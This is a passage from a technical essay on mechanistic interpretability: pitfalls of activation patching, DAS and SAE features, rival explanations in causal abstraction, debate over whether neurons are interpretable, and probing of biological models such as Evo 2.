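In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers can't read. Patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that column they removed the part that three name-copying heads don't read.)

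They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. In a larger GPT-2 model, they could change a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by patching one direction in an MLP, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

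### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part can rule out a good direction.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It copies its input into the first and third of three hidden numbers and keeps the second at 0. The output is twice the second number plus the third. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The third number therefore carries the signal. But raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, meaning a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from the input of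 5 into the input of 1 along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original increase.

This result depends on whether the researcher rescales (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one before patching, as the original code does. With rescaling, the patch gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the test look worse. The illusory diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the good direction keeps. Neither version of the test identifies the good direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues' objection to the toy example holds. Makelov and colleagues note that the example's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden numbers would make the illusory direction the meaningful one.

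Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table refer to the logarithm of the odds. The model typically starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction would leave them at about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is still a large effect for one component, since several components often contribute to the same signal and three like this one would reliably change the answer. The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts and might not work on any others.

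The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. In their own DAS experiments, Wu and colleagues changed the answer in 70% of cases by patching the residual stream and in 4% by patching the MLP. The groups disagree about what the MLP result means. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, partly because a similar direction should exist in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would regard such a direction as an interesting fact about the network. But even on their view, the patch doesn't show that the MLP supplies name order without an intervention, which is needed to claim that the network uses the direction.

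*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) instead compares the effect of patching each learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. The MLP direction fails this comparison because its effect is 46.7%, while the whole MLP's is −8%. But the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). The rest of the activation may counteract the direction's effect, or DAS may have added some dormant effect to a genuine feature. Either way, the patch probably overstates how much the direction contributes in the unmodified model.

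Another response is to choose directions without looking at their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about one another as possible before patching them. This would rule out the diagonal in the two-number example, because on natural inputs the strength along it always equals the strength along the other diagonal, $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$, so each determines the other. Patching changes only one of them, which produces a combination that never occurs naturally.

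### Activations the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. It mentions patching experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

Steering can also push a feature far beyond its natural range. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, describes an experiment in which Anthropic clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum natural strength. The model had answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. With the feature clamped, it answered "Walk across the bridge." In the paper's own tests of similar steering in Llama 3.1, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the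 context. An effect that appears only at five times the natural maximum shows what the direction can do in conditions that the model never creates by itself.

An unnatural activation can be harmless. In the two-number example, changing (−1, 0) to (15, 0) moves the activation very far from any natural one, but the output stays the same because nothing uses the first number. Changing (−1, 0) to (0, 1) is a much smaller edit, but it produces a false pass. *Addressing divergent representations* calls this second kind of divergence pernicious and warns that it can also cause dormant changes in behaviour.

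Limiting the size of the edit doesn't solve the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than the distance between the two original activations. In the example, the patch moves the activation by about 1.4, while the two original activations are 2 apart.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) measures how often interventions rely on hidden routes by planting such routes in language models. The planted routes were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved normally and Liu could tell exactly which interventions depended on the routes. When Liu trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on a gender task with the planted routes present, 81–100% of its successful interventions relied mainly on them. DAS still succeeded when it could not use the genuine subspace, mostly through the planted routes. In GPT-2,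 penalising patches that pushed later activations away from natural ones reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted routes from nearly all to under 5%.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Liu found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, none of 2,232 successes did so when DAS had to avoid one component. Hidden routes may therefore be rare, at least among interventions that succeed. But because the measure checks units individually, it could miss a route spread across many units that each stay within their normal range. Liu's finding also doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier GPT-2 result, since that patch shifted the model's preference but rarely changed its answer.

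### Checking the natural pathway

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend checking whether an intervention works through the route that the unmodified model uses. Their example has three numbers, and the output is the second plus the third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. A researcher who wants to know what makes the difference could patch from A into B in several ways:

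| What the researcher patches from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal of the first and second | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal distinguishes A from B, and patching it gives exactly the output that A would have given. But the patch leaves the third number at 0, and the third number is the one that makes A's output 1. A researcher who looked only at the output could easily make the mistake of concluding that the model uses the diagonal. Patching the first and second numbers separately reveals this mistake, because neither patch has any effect alone.

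Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a successful intervention does not necessarily validate the proposed account of the unmodified computation. It shows what the manipulation causes, and the feature may still be useful for controlling the model. Their example is an illustration, and they do not claim that all trained SAEs have this fault.

The check is harder in a real model because nobody knows in advance which numbers matter. Makelov and colleagues did it for their residual-stream direction by finding what writes to it and what reads it. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal name order write to the direction. It is also close to the change that most affects where the later name-copying heads attend, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0.03). Every signal from earlier components at that position has to pass through the residual stream,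 so Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions there rather than in an MLP.

A researcher could record which later heads and MLPs respond to the zinc direction in proteins that naturally bind zinc, then check whether the same ones respond after a patch. If the patch's effect depends on a head that never responds to the direction in those proteins, the patch is probably acting through a pathway the model doesn't use for them.

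### When removing a used feature changes nothing

False failures often happen because a model has more than one way to produce the same output. Suppose two components each detect zinc, and either is enough for the model to give cysteine a probability of 0.70 at a hidden position. The probability falls to 0.10 only when both are removed.

| What the researcher removes | Probability of cysteine | Fall |
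|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | – |
| Component A | 0.70 | 0 |
| Component B | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If removing either component alone leaves the probability unchanged but removing both lowers it by 0.60, a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Such non-additive effects can also look too large. If both components were necessary, removing either would lower the probability by 0.60, and the two falls would add up to 1.20, twice the fall from removing both.

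The numbers in the table have two possible explanations. Both components may detect zinc in every protein, making them duplicates. Or component B may be a backup that does nothing until someone removes A. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found such backups in large language models, where later components became active after an earlier one was ablated. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 in the task with Mary and John, where a group of backup heads act somewhat like the main name-copying heads.

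To tell duplicates from a backup, a researcher can measure what B adds to the residual stream before and after removing A. If B contributes only after the removal, then B is the backup and the unmodified model was using A, even though removing A left the output unchanged. A backup causes a false failure much as the diagonal causes a false pass, because in both cases the intervention activates a route that the unmodified model does not use.

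### Non-additivity in single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026) reports a possible case of redundancy in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched a database of known regulatory relationships between genes. If the model relied on the best-matching heads, removing them should have made it worse at predicting which genes respond when researchers silence another gene.

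Prediction quality barely changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.704 and the model without the top 50 heads scored 0.701, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a statistically significant but very small drop. The ablations did change the model internally. Removing the best-matching heads changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random ones. Kendiukhov interprets this as distributed redundancy, meaning the relevant computation is spread over many components and the model can do without any small group of them.

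The best-matching heads may also be irrelevant to this task, or the test may have measured the wrong thing. The full model's score of 0.704 equals the preprint's score for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests read their scores from that layer, removing later components could not have affected them. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when Kendiukhov removed all the heads in layer 14, and again when the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 were removed. The match with known regulation is strongest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may also have come too late to affect the score.

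The same project produced more direct evidence of non-additivity in activation patching. For 16 pairs of runs, it compared the total effect of patching with the sum of the effects of patching components individually. In 10 of them, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain. The median gap was at least 72.5% of the total effect. Gaps this large can make a ranking of components by individual effect wrong. These measurements come only from biological models, so they don't show how large the problem is in language models.

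Shapley values are one way to account for such interactions. A component's Shapley value is the effect of removing it, averaged over every possible order of removal. In the zinc example, removing A has no effect if A is removed first and an effect of 0.60 if it is removed second, so its value is 0.30, as is B's. This is better than giving both components 0, but the values would be the same if B were a backup that the unmodified model never used, because Shapley values divide up the effects of interventions, which can include effects that never occur naturally.

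### What joint ablation costs and leaves open

The number of tests grows quickly when components are tested in combination. Geneformer's 324 heads form 52,326 pairs and about 5.6 million groups of three. An SAE with 10,000 features has almost 50 million pairs. Even a shortlist of 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Each combination also adds a test to correct for, so with 1,225 pairs the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00004.

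Removing a whole group at once, such as every feature that responds to zinc, takes less compute. If removing each feature separately has no effect but removing the group does, some of the features are probably redundant. The researcher can then put features back one at a time to see which restore the prediction.

A successful joint ablation doesn't show which components the unmodified model uses, because duplicates and backups give the same result. Removing many features also moves the activation further from what the model normally produces, so the researcher needs matched control groups of the same size to rule out general damage. If removing the whole group has no effect, the model could still have another route to the same output outside the group, so joint ablation can make it less likely that redundancy is hiding a used feature, but can't rule this out.

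### What "demonstrably uses" must include

A change in the output is therefore too weak a test in some cases and too strict in others. The diagonal direction changes the output even though the unmodified model doesn't use it. A feature with a backup may not change the output when removed, even though the unmodified model does use it. A better definition would be:

A model demonstrably uses a feature on a stated set of inputs if three conditions hold. First, the feature varies across those inputs. Second, later components respond to that variation. Third, changing the feature within its natural range changes what those components compute in the way the claim predicts, and does so through the same route that the unmodified model uses.

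To test the zinc direction, a researcher would first show that the part of it that can affect later layers differs between residues that bind zinc and residues that don't. The researcher would then set the direction's strength to values taken from real proteins, check that the resulting activations resemble natural ones, and identify the components that carry the effect. It would also help to compare the result with patching the whole activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, the researcher needs to explain why before claiming that the model uses the direction.

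The definition refers to the computation of later components because a backup component can hide an effect on the final output. Suppose removing the zinc direction changes what the next layer's heads do, but another component compensates two layers later, so the model's prediction stays the same. A researcher who measures only the prediction would miss the change in the heads. To claim that the model does not use the direction, the researcher would also need to show that removing it does not change the computation of the components that read it.

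## Whether the feature that passes is the only candidate

Even a direction that meets every condition for demonstrable use can have rivals that meet them equally well. Suppose a later layer of a protein model reads two numbers from the activation at a residue. The first, $h_1$, measures how well the nearby cysteines are placed to bind zinc, and the second, $h_2$, does the same for histidines. The layer adds them to get a score for zinc binding:

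$$\text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

One researcher reports two features, a cysteine feature and a histidine feature. A colleague turns the axes by 45 degrees and describes the same activation with

$$s = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The output is now $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the colleague reports a single zinc feature, $s$, and adds that the model doesn't use $t$. To compare the two reports, they ablate all four directions at a residue where the activation is (3, 1) and the output is 4.

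| Direction removed | Activation left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (3, 0) | 3 |
| $s$ | (1, −1) | 0 |
| $t$ | (2, 2) | 4 |

Both researchers predict every row correctly, and they would also agree about any patching or steering experiment, because they have written the same function in different coordinates. Neither description depends on a dormant route, since $h_1$ and $h_2$ both vary across natural proteins and the layer uses both.

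Many other directions are also candidates. A step of length one along the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ changes the output by $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which is zero only along $t$, so every other direction in the plane counts as used. For example, a step along (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 1.4.

The rest of the model can make one description more convenient, though both would still be correct. If another component reads $h_1$ alone, perhaps to predict bonds between cysteines, the colleague has to admit that the model uses $t$, and the one-feature report loses its main advantage.

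### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers usually get their directions from an SAE, so it matters whether different SAEs give the same ones. Some hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define such a set as unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones).

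Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already given reason for doubt in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

To compare dictionaries systematically, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how well the combined SAE reconstructed the activations. If adding a feature reduces the error, the smaller SAE had missed some information. If it increases the error, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, and it should replace the related features there instead of being added alongside them.

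They applied this to SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they sorted the features in the larger SAE by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller one. A feature counted as new if that similarity was below 0.7 in GPT-2 or 0.4 in Gemma, cut-offs they chose after exploring the data.

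The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which doesn't fit the idea that larger SAEs simply divide features more finely. Leask and colleagues think these features are combinations of the smaller SAE's features. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each pair, such as "blue square".

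The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square has strength 1 along both. Using the two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction of length one, halfway between them, gives the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training will therefore favour a "blue square" feature if the dictionary has room for it, regardless of how the network uses colour and shape.

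To look for such combinations in real SAEs, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and these parts resembled features from smaller SAEs.

None of these measurements shows which features the later layers use. Stitching tests how well an SAE reconstructs an activation, and taking a direction apart tests the dictionary. A defender of canonical features could say that they exist and that SAEs are bad at finding them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist, and recommend trying several SAE sizes to see which suits the task. Under the use criterion, "Einstein" and "scientist" could therefore both pass an intervention test, and a researcher would report whichever the chosen dictionary contained.

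### Different starting points and missing cases

The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights as well as the size of its dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

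The model may still use a feature that appears in only one run. In the example of $h_1 + h_2$, one run could find (1, 0) and another (0.6, 0.8), and both would pass. The low overlap is more of a problem for anyone who reports a passing feature as *the* model's feature, since with a different random start they might have tested and reported another.

An SAE can also learn a feature with odd gaps, a problem that Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024. For example, a feature that is active on words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that first-letter information. This lowers the sparsity penalty in the same way as "blue square".

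Absorption could easily affect the zinc feature. All zinc fingers bind zinc, so an SAE might learn a zinc-finger feature that includes the zinc direction, and use its general zinc feature only at other sites. Ablating the general feature by subtracting its contribution would then change nothing at zinc fingers, where that feature is already inactive. This wouldn't show that the model ignores zinc there. Erasing everything along the zinc direction could still damage its predictions, because the zinc-finger feature also contributes to that direction.

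### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers start with a hypothesis about the whole computation instead of using a dictionary. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is a simpler algorithm, and researchers test it by swapping internal values between inputs and checking that the network and the algorithm respond alike.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. One algorithm computes $v_1$, whether the objects in the first pair match, then $v_2$, whether those in the second pair match, and answers "yes" if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the same.

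In the input (A, A, B, C), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In another input, (D, E, F, F), the first pair doesn't match. If a researcher copies $v_1$ from the second input into the algorithm's run on the first, neither pair counts as matching and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". The researcher then copies the part of the network's activation that is supposed to hold $v_1$ between the same two runs. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the network passes one test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

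Deciding where $v_1$ is in the activation is difficult. Researchers do this with an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. They swap the numbers assigned to $v_1$ and then run the map backwards to get an ordinary activation. The simplest map leaves the activation unchanged and assigns whole neurons to variables. DAS allows a rotation, so a variable can lie along any direction or in any subspace.

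### When any algorithm fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map must be so simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. They assume that:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts and protein sequences can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
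- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about different inputs almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

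The basic reason is that an activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It converts each activation into the values that the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, it converts the new combination of values into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every swap succeeds, but the map implements the algorithm, and the network itself may do something quite different.

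This proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using small reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On the task with four objects, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a conclusion about where the network held a variable had depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights.

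They got an even stronger result on a version of the task with Mary and John. Only the two largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned it. But non-linear maps could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. The proof assumes that the network can solve the task, but in these experiments a match was possible even when it couldn't.

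Complex maps did not fit every algorithm, however. A third algorithm for the four objects, which copies the first object and computes the answer from it, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the activations do seem to contain the first object. In practice, the danger depends on how much freedom the map has as well as on the theorem.

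### Several circuits for one behaviour

A similar problem affects circuit discovery. In the earlier example of two redundant zinc detectors, a circuit that includes either detector without the other reproduces the model's prediction. A researcher who stops after finding one such circuit has no reason to suspect another exists.

Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. A component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 1 stands for "false", the same component computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Interventions cannot distinguish between these interpretations unless something else in the network determines what 1 stands for.

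In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations of networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. Exhaustive searches like this are possible only in tiny networks, so they don't show how many rival explanations a large model has, and nobody can check that it has only one.

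### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct response is to restrict the alignment map, usually to rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result then no longer applies. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how the network stores information, and they cite growing evidence that some concepts are not encoded linearly. In GPT-2, for example, Leask and colleagues describe a group of SAE features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction is enough to tell which day it is. Restricting the map to rotations also doesn't rule out $h_1 + h_2$, because the second researcher got $s$ and $t$ from $h_1$ and $h_2$ by a rotation.

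Researchers could instead prefer the simplest account that works. The Pythia experiments partly support this. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity needed for a match is therefore evidence about what the model has learned, even when the existence of a match is not.

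But there is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity, for example to decide whether a rotation with 90% accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 99%. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Which description is simpler also depends on what it has to explain. A single zinc feature is simpler than separate cysteine and histidine features for predicting the output of $h_1 + h_2$, but the separate features may be simpler for explaining how earlier layers produced the activation.

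Testing on new data is a good way to detect maps that have memorised their training examples. The map in the proof is an extreme case of memorisation, and Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. However, they measured accuracy on held-out data and random networks still did well, so new examples of the same kind are evidently not enough. A harder test would use sentence patterns or protein families absent from the map's training data. When two descriptions agree on every input, as those of $h_1 + h_2$ do, no new data can distinguish them.

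A researcher can instead claim less and report only what all the equally good descriptions have in common, much as an electrician measures differences in voltage without looking for a true zero. In the zinc example, everyone can agree that the output depends on the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and not on their difference, and whether there are "really" one or two features is then a question about notation.

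Making a claim about an equivalence class of descriptions seems the best response to harmless differences such as a rotation of the axes, but the map between the network and the algorithm must still be restricted. If every algorithm for a task fits the network, all they share is that they give the right answers, which the researcher knew before looking inside. The claim is therefore informative only if the researcher has first said which descriptions are allowed.

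### The case for neurons

Neurons could offer a less arbitrary choice. In an MLP, the network applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately, so the architecture itself treats some axes differently from others. Suppose that in the earlier example the layer sets negative numbers to zero before adding:

$$\text{output} = \max(0, h_1) + \max(0, h_2)$$

The activations (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same $s$, but now their outputs are 2 and 3. The colleague can no longer predict the output from $s$ alone, while the original axes still give a simple formula. This advantage applies to neurons in MLPs but not to the residual stream, where researchers often train SAEs, because the residual stream has no such step for each entry.

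Researchers who study neurons also have fewer choices to make. Two laboratories studying the same model have the same list of neurons, and neither has to choose a dictionary size or random seed. The usual objection is that neurons are hard to understand. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, which was a large part of the reason for training SAEs.

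Two pieces of work from 2026 challenge that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and they use gradients to trace circuits through those neurons. Gradients come closer to showing that the model uses a neuron than a list of what activates it does.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes the bolder claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He had helped make the standard case that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

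Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and picks up related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to strings in web addresses that looked random but turned out to be encoded words containing "pr".

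His figures come from two models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, he took a random sample of 500 and, working with AI tools, judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately and called them poles. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, gives these preliminary estimates:

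| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

With a sample of 500, chance would usually move the 70% by no more than about 4 percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one job. The news aggregator HeadTopics, in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, notes that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds used and that the work has not been peer reviewed. Mowshowitz also warns that the apparent rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models, and the 2023 project judged neurons by a different measure.

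Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him, and that he does not consider the work a significant update for the field as a whole.

With enough ingenuity, a researcher can find something in common among almost any set of examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that they could all be made in Italy. Choosing a label can therefore give a researcher the same kind of freedom that a complicated alignment map does.

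"V shape" may still be a good label. It makes predictions, and the dobermann and the snail are reasonable tests of them. But a share such as 90% needs a comparison. Researchers could run the same tools on an equal number of random directions from the same layers, then check the labels on examples that weren't used to produce them. If nearly as many random directions appeared to have one main job, the result would not favour neurons over random directions.

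Other evidence suggests that the mixtures are not accidental. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that combinations of meanings carry over between models with different designs and training. But they describe the associations as not fully intelligible, so their result supports Cammarata's claim that neurons group things for a reason more than his claim that people can understand it.

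The percentages describe what neurons respond to, which leaves open whether the model uses those neurons in the way their labels suggest. Neither the Hindustan Times nor IBTimes UK mentions an ablation or steering test behind the percentages. Yet Cammarata thinks of neurons in terms of their effects. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". Researchers would have to intervene on the neurons to test that.

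Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In the Hindustan Times, he imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The point is the same as in the example of $h_1 + h_2$. Someone could label a cysteine neuron and a histidine neuron perfectly and still miss that a later layer adds them to predict zinc binding.

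Protein models will be a hard test for this approach, because Simon and Zou could match few of ESM-2's neurons to biological concepts. Cammarata could reply that ESM-2 is small and that a neuron's function need not correspond to an entry in a protein database. Both points are reasonable, but biologists would still have to work out what such a neuron does without a known concept to check it against.

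## What the tests show in models of DNA, cells and proteins

Researchers looking for features in biological models have mostly started from existing biological knowledge, such as the family tree of bacteria, databases of gene regulation or annotated proteins, so they have a concept to check a feature against. A match doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly in some models than in others.

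### The tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next base in DNA sequences from all domains of life. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, reports in its research update *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) that evolutionary distances between species correspond to distances along a curved surface in the model's activations.

The researchers took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from GTDB, a public database that includes their evolutionary tree. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how many mutations separate their versions of 120 marker genes. For each species, the researchers ran Evo 2 on random stretches of 4,000 bases, covering about 5% of the genome. They averaged the activations at layer 24 over the second half of every stretch to get one long list of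 numbers per species. They chose layer 24 because probes for taxonomic groups worked best there.

The simplest way to compare two species is to measure the angle between their averages, but on a curved surface this can understate the distance, much as a tunnel through the Earth is shorter than the route over the ground. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected all the species, and measured the shortest path along the links. For example, if species A and C are 30 degrees apart but linked only through B, which is 20 degrees from each, the path between them is 40 degrees long. These path lengths rose roughly in a straight line with evolutionary distance, except at the very largest distances, nearly all of which involved the Mycoplasmatales, an unusual order of bacteria.

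Goodfire also trained a projection onto 10 dimensions to make the distances between species directly match their evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in training and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree held out of training. These 10 dimensions account for about 70% of the variation among the species averages.

A researcher can therefore read evolutionary distance from Evo 2's averaged activations. But Goodfire did not ablate, patch or steer anything along these dimensions, so its results don't show whether Evo 2 uses that information. In an earlier post about Evo 2, Goodfire described its experiments with steering features to guide DNA generation as preliminary.

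### Similar species have similar DNA

Related species have similar DNA, so almost anything computed from their DNA will be similar too. For example, one simple encoding represents each base as four numbers, with a 1 in the place for A, C, G or T and zeros elsewhere. Two sequences that differ at $n$ positions have a squared distance of $2n$, so the number of mutations can be calculated from the encoding alone, without a trained model.

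Goodfire's random sampling deals with this simple version of the problem. If the researchers sample 5% of each of two genomes independently, only 0.25% of the corresponding positions will be in both samples, so the averages for two related species can't be similar just because Evo 2 processed nearly the same genes twice.

But averaging preserves any pattern that runs through a whole genome, such as its GC content, the share of bases that are G or C. Five percent of a 4-million-base genome is 50 stretches, whose second halves contain 100,000 bases in total. If the bases were independent, the sampling error in GC content would be about 0.16 percentage points, so a difference of two points between species would be easy to detect. Real bases aren't independent, so the error is larger, but the average should still be quite precise. Related species tend to have similar GC content and similar preferences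 among codons, the three-base units that specify amino acids.

Goodfire compares how often a species uses different short combinations of bases to an author's writing style. It trained a separate model to predict each species' position in the 10-dimensional space from the frequencies of all combinations of up to four bases. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true positions, so these frequencies account for roughly 81% of the variation.

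A serious objection remains, because a network that only counted short combinations would have similar activations for related species. A researcher could train a projection to read evolutionary distances from those counts even if nothing in the network used the distances, just as a classifier might extract a forecast from a computer game's memory.

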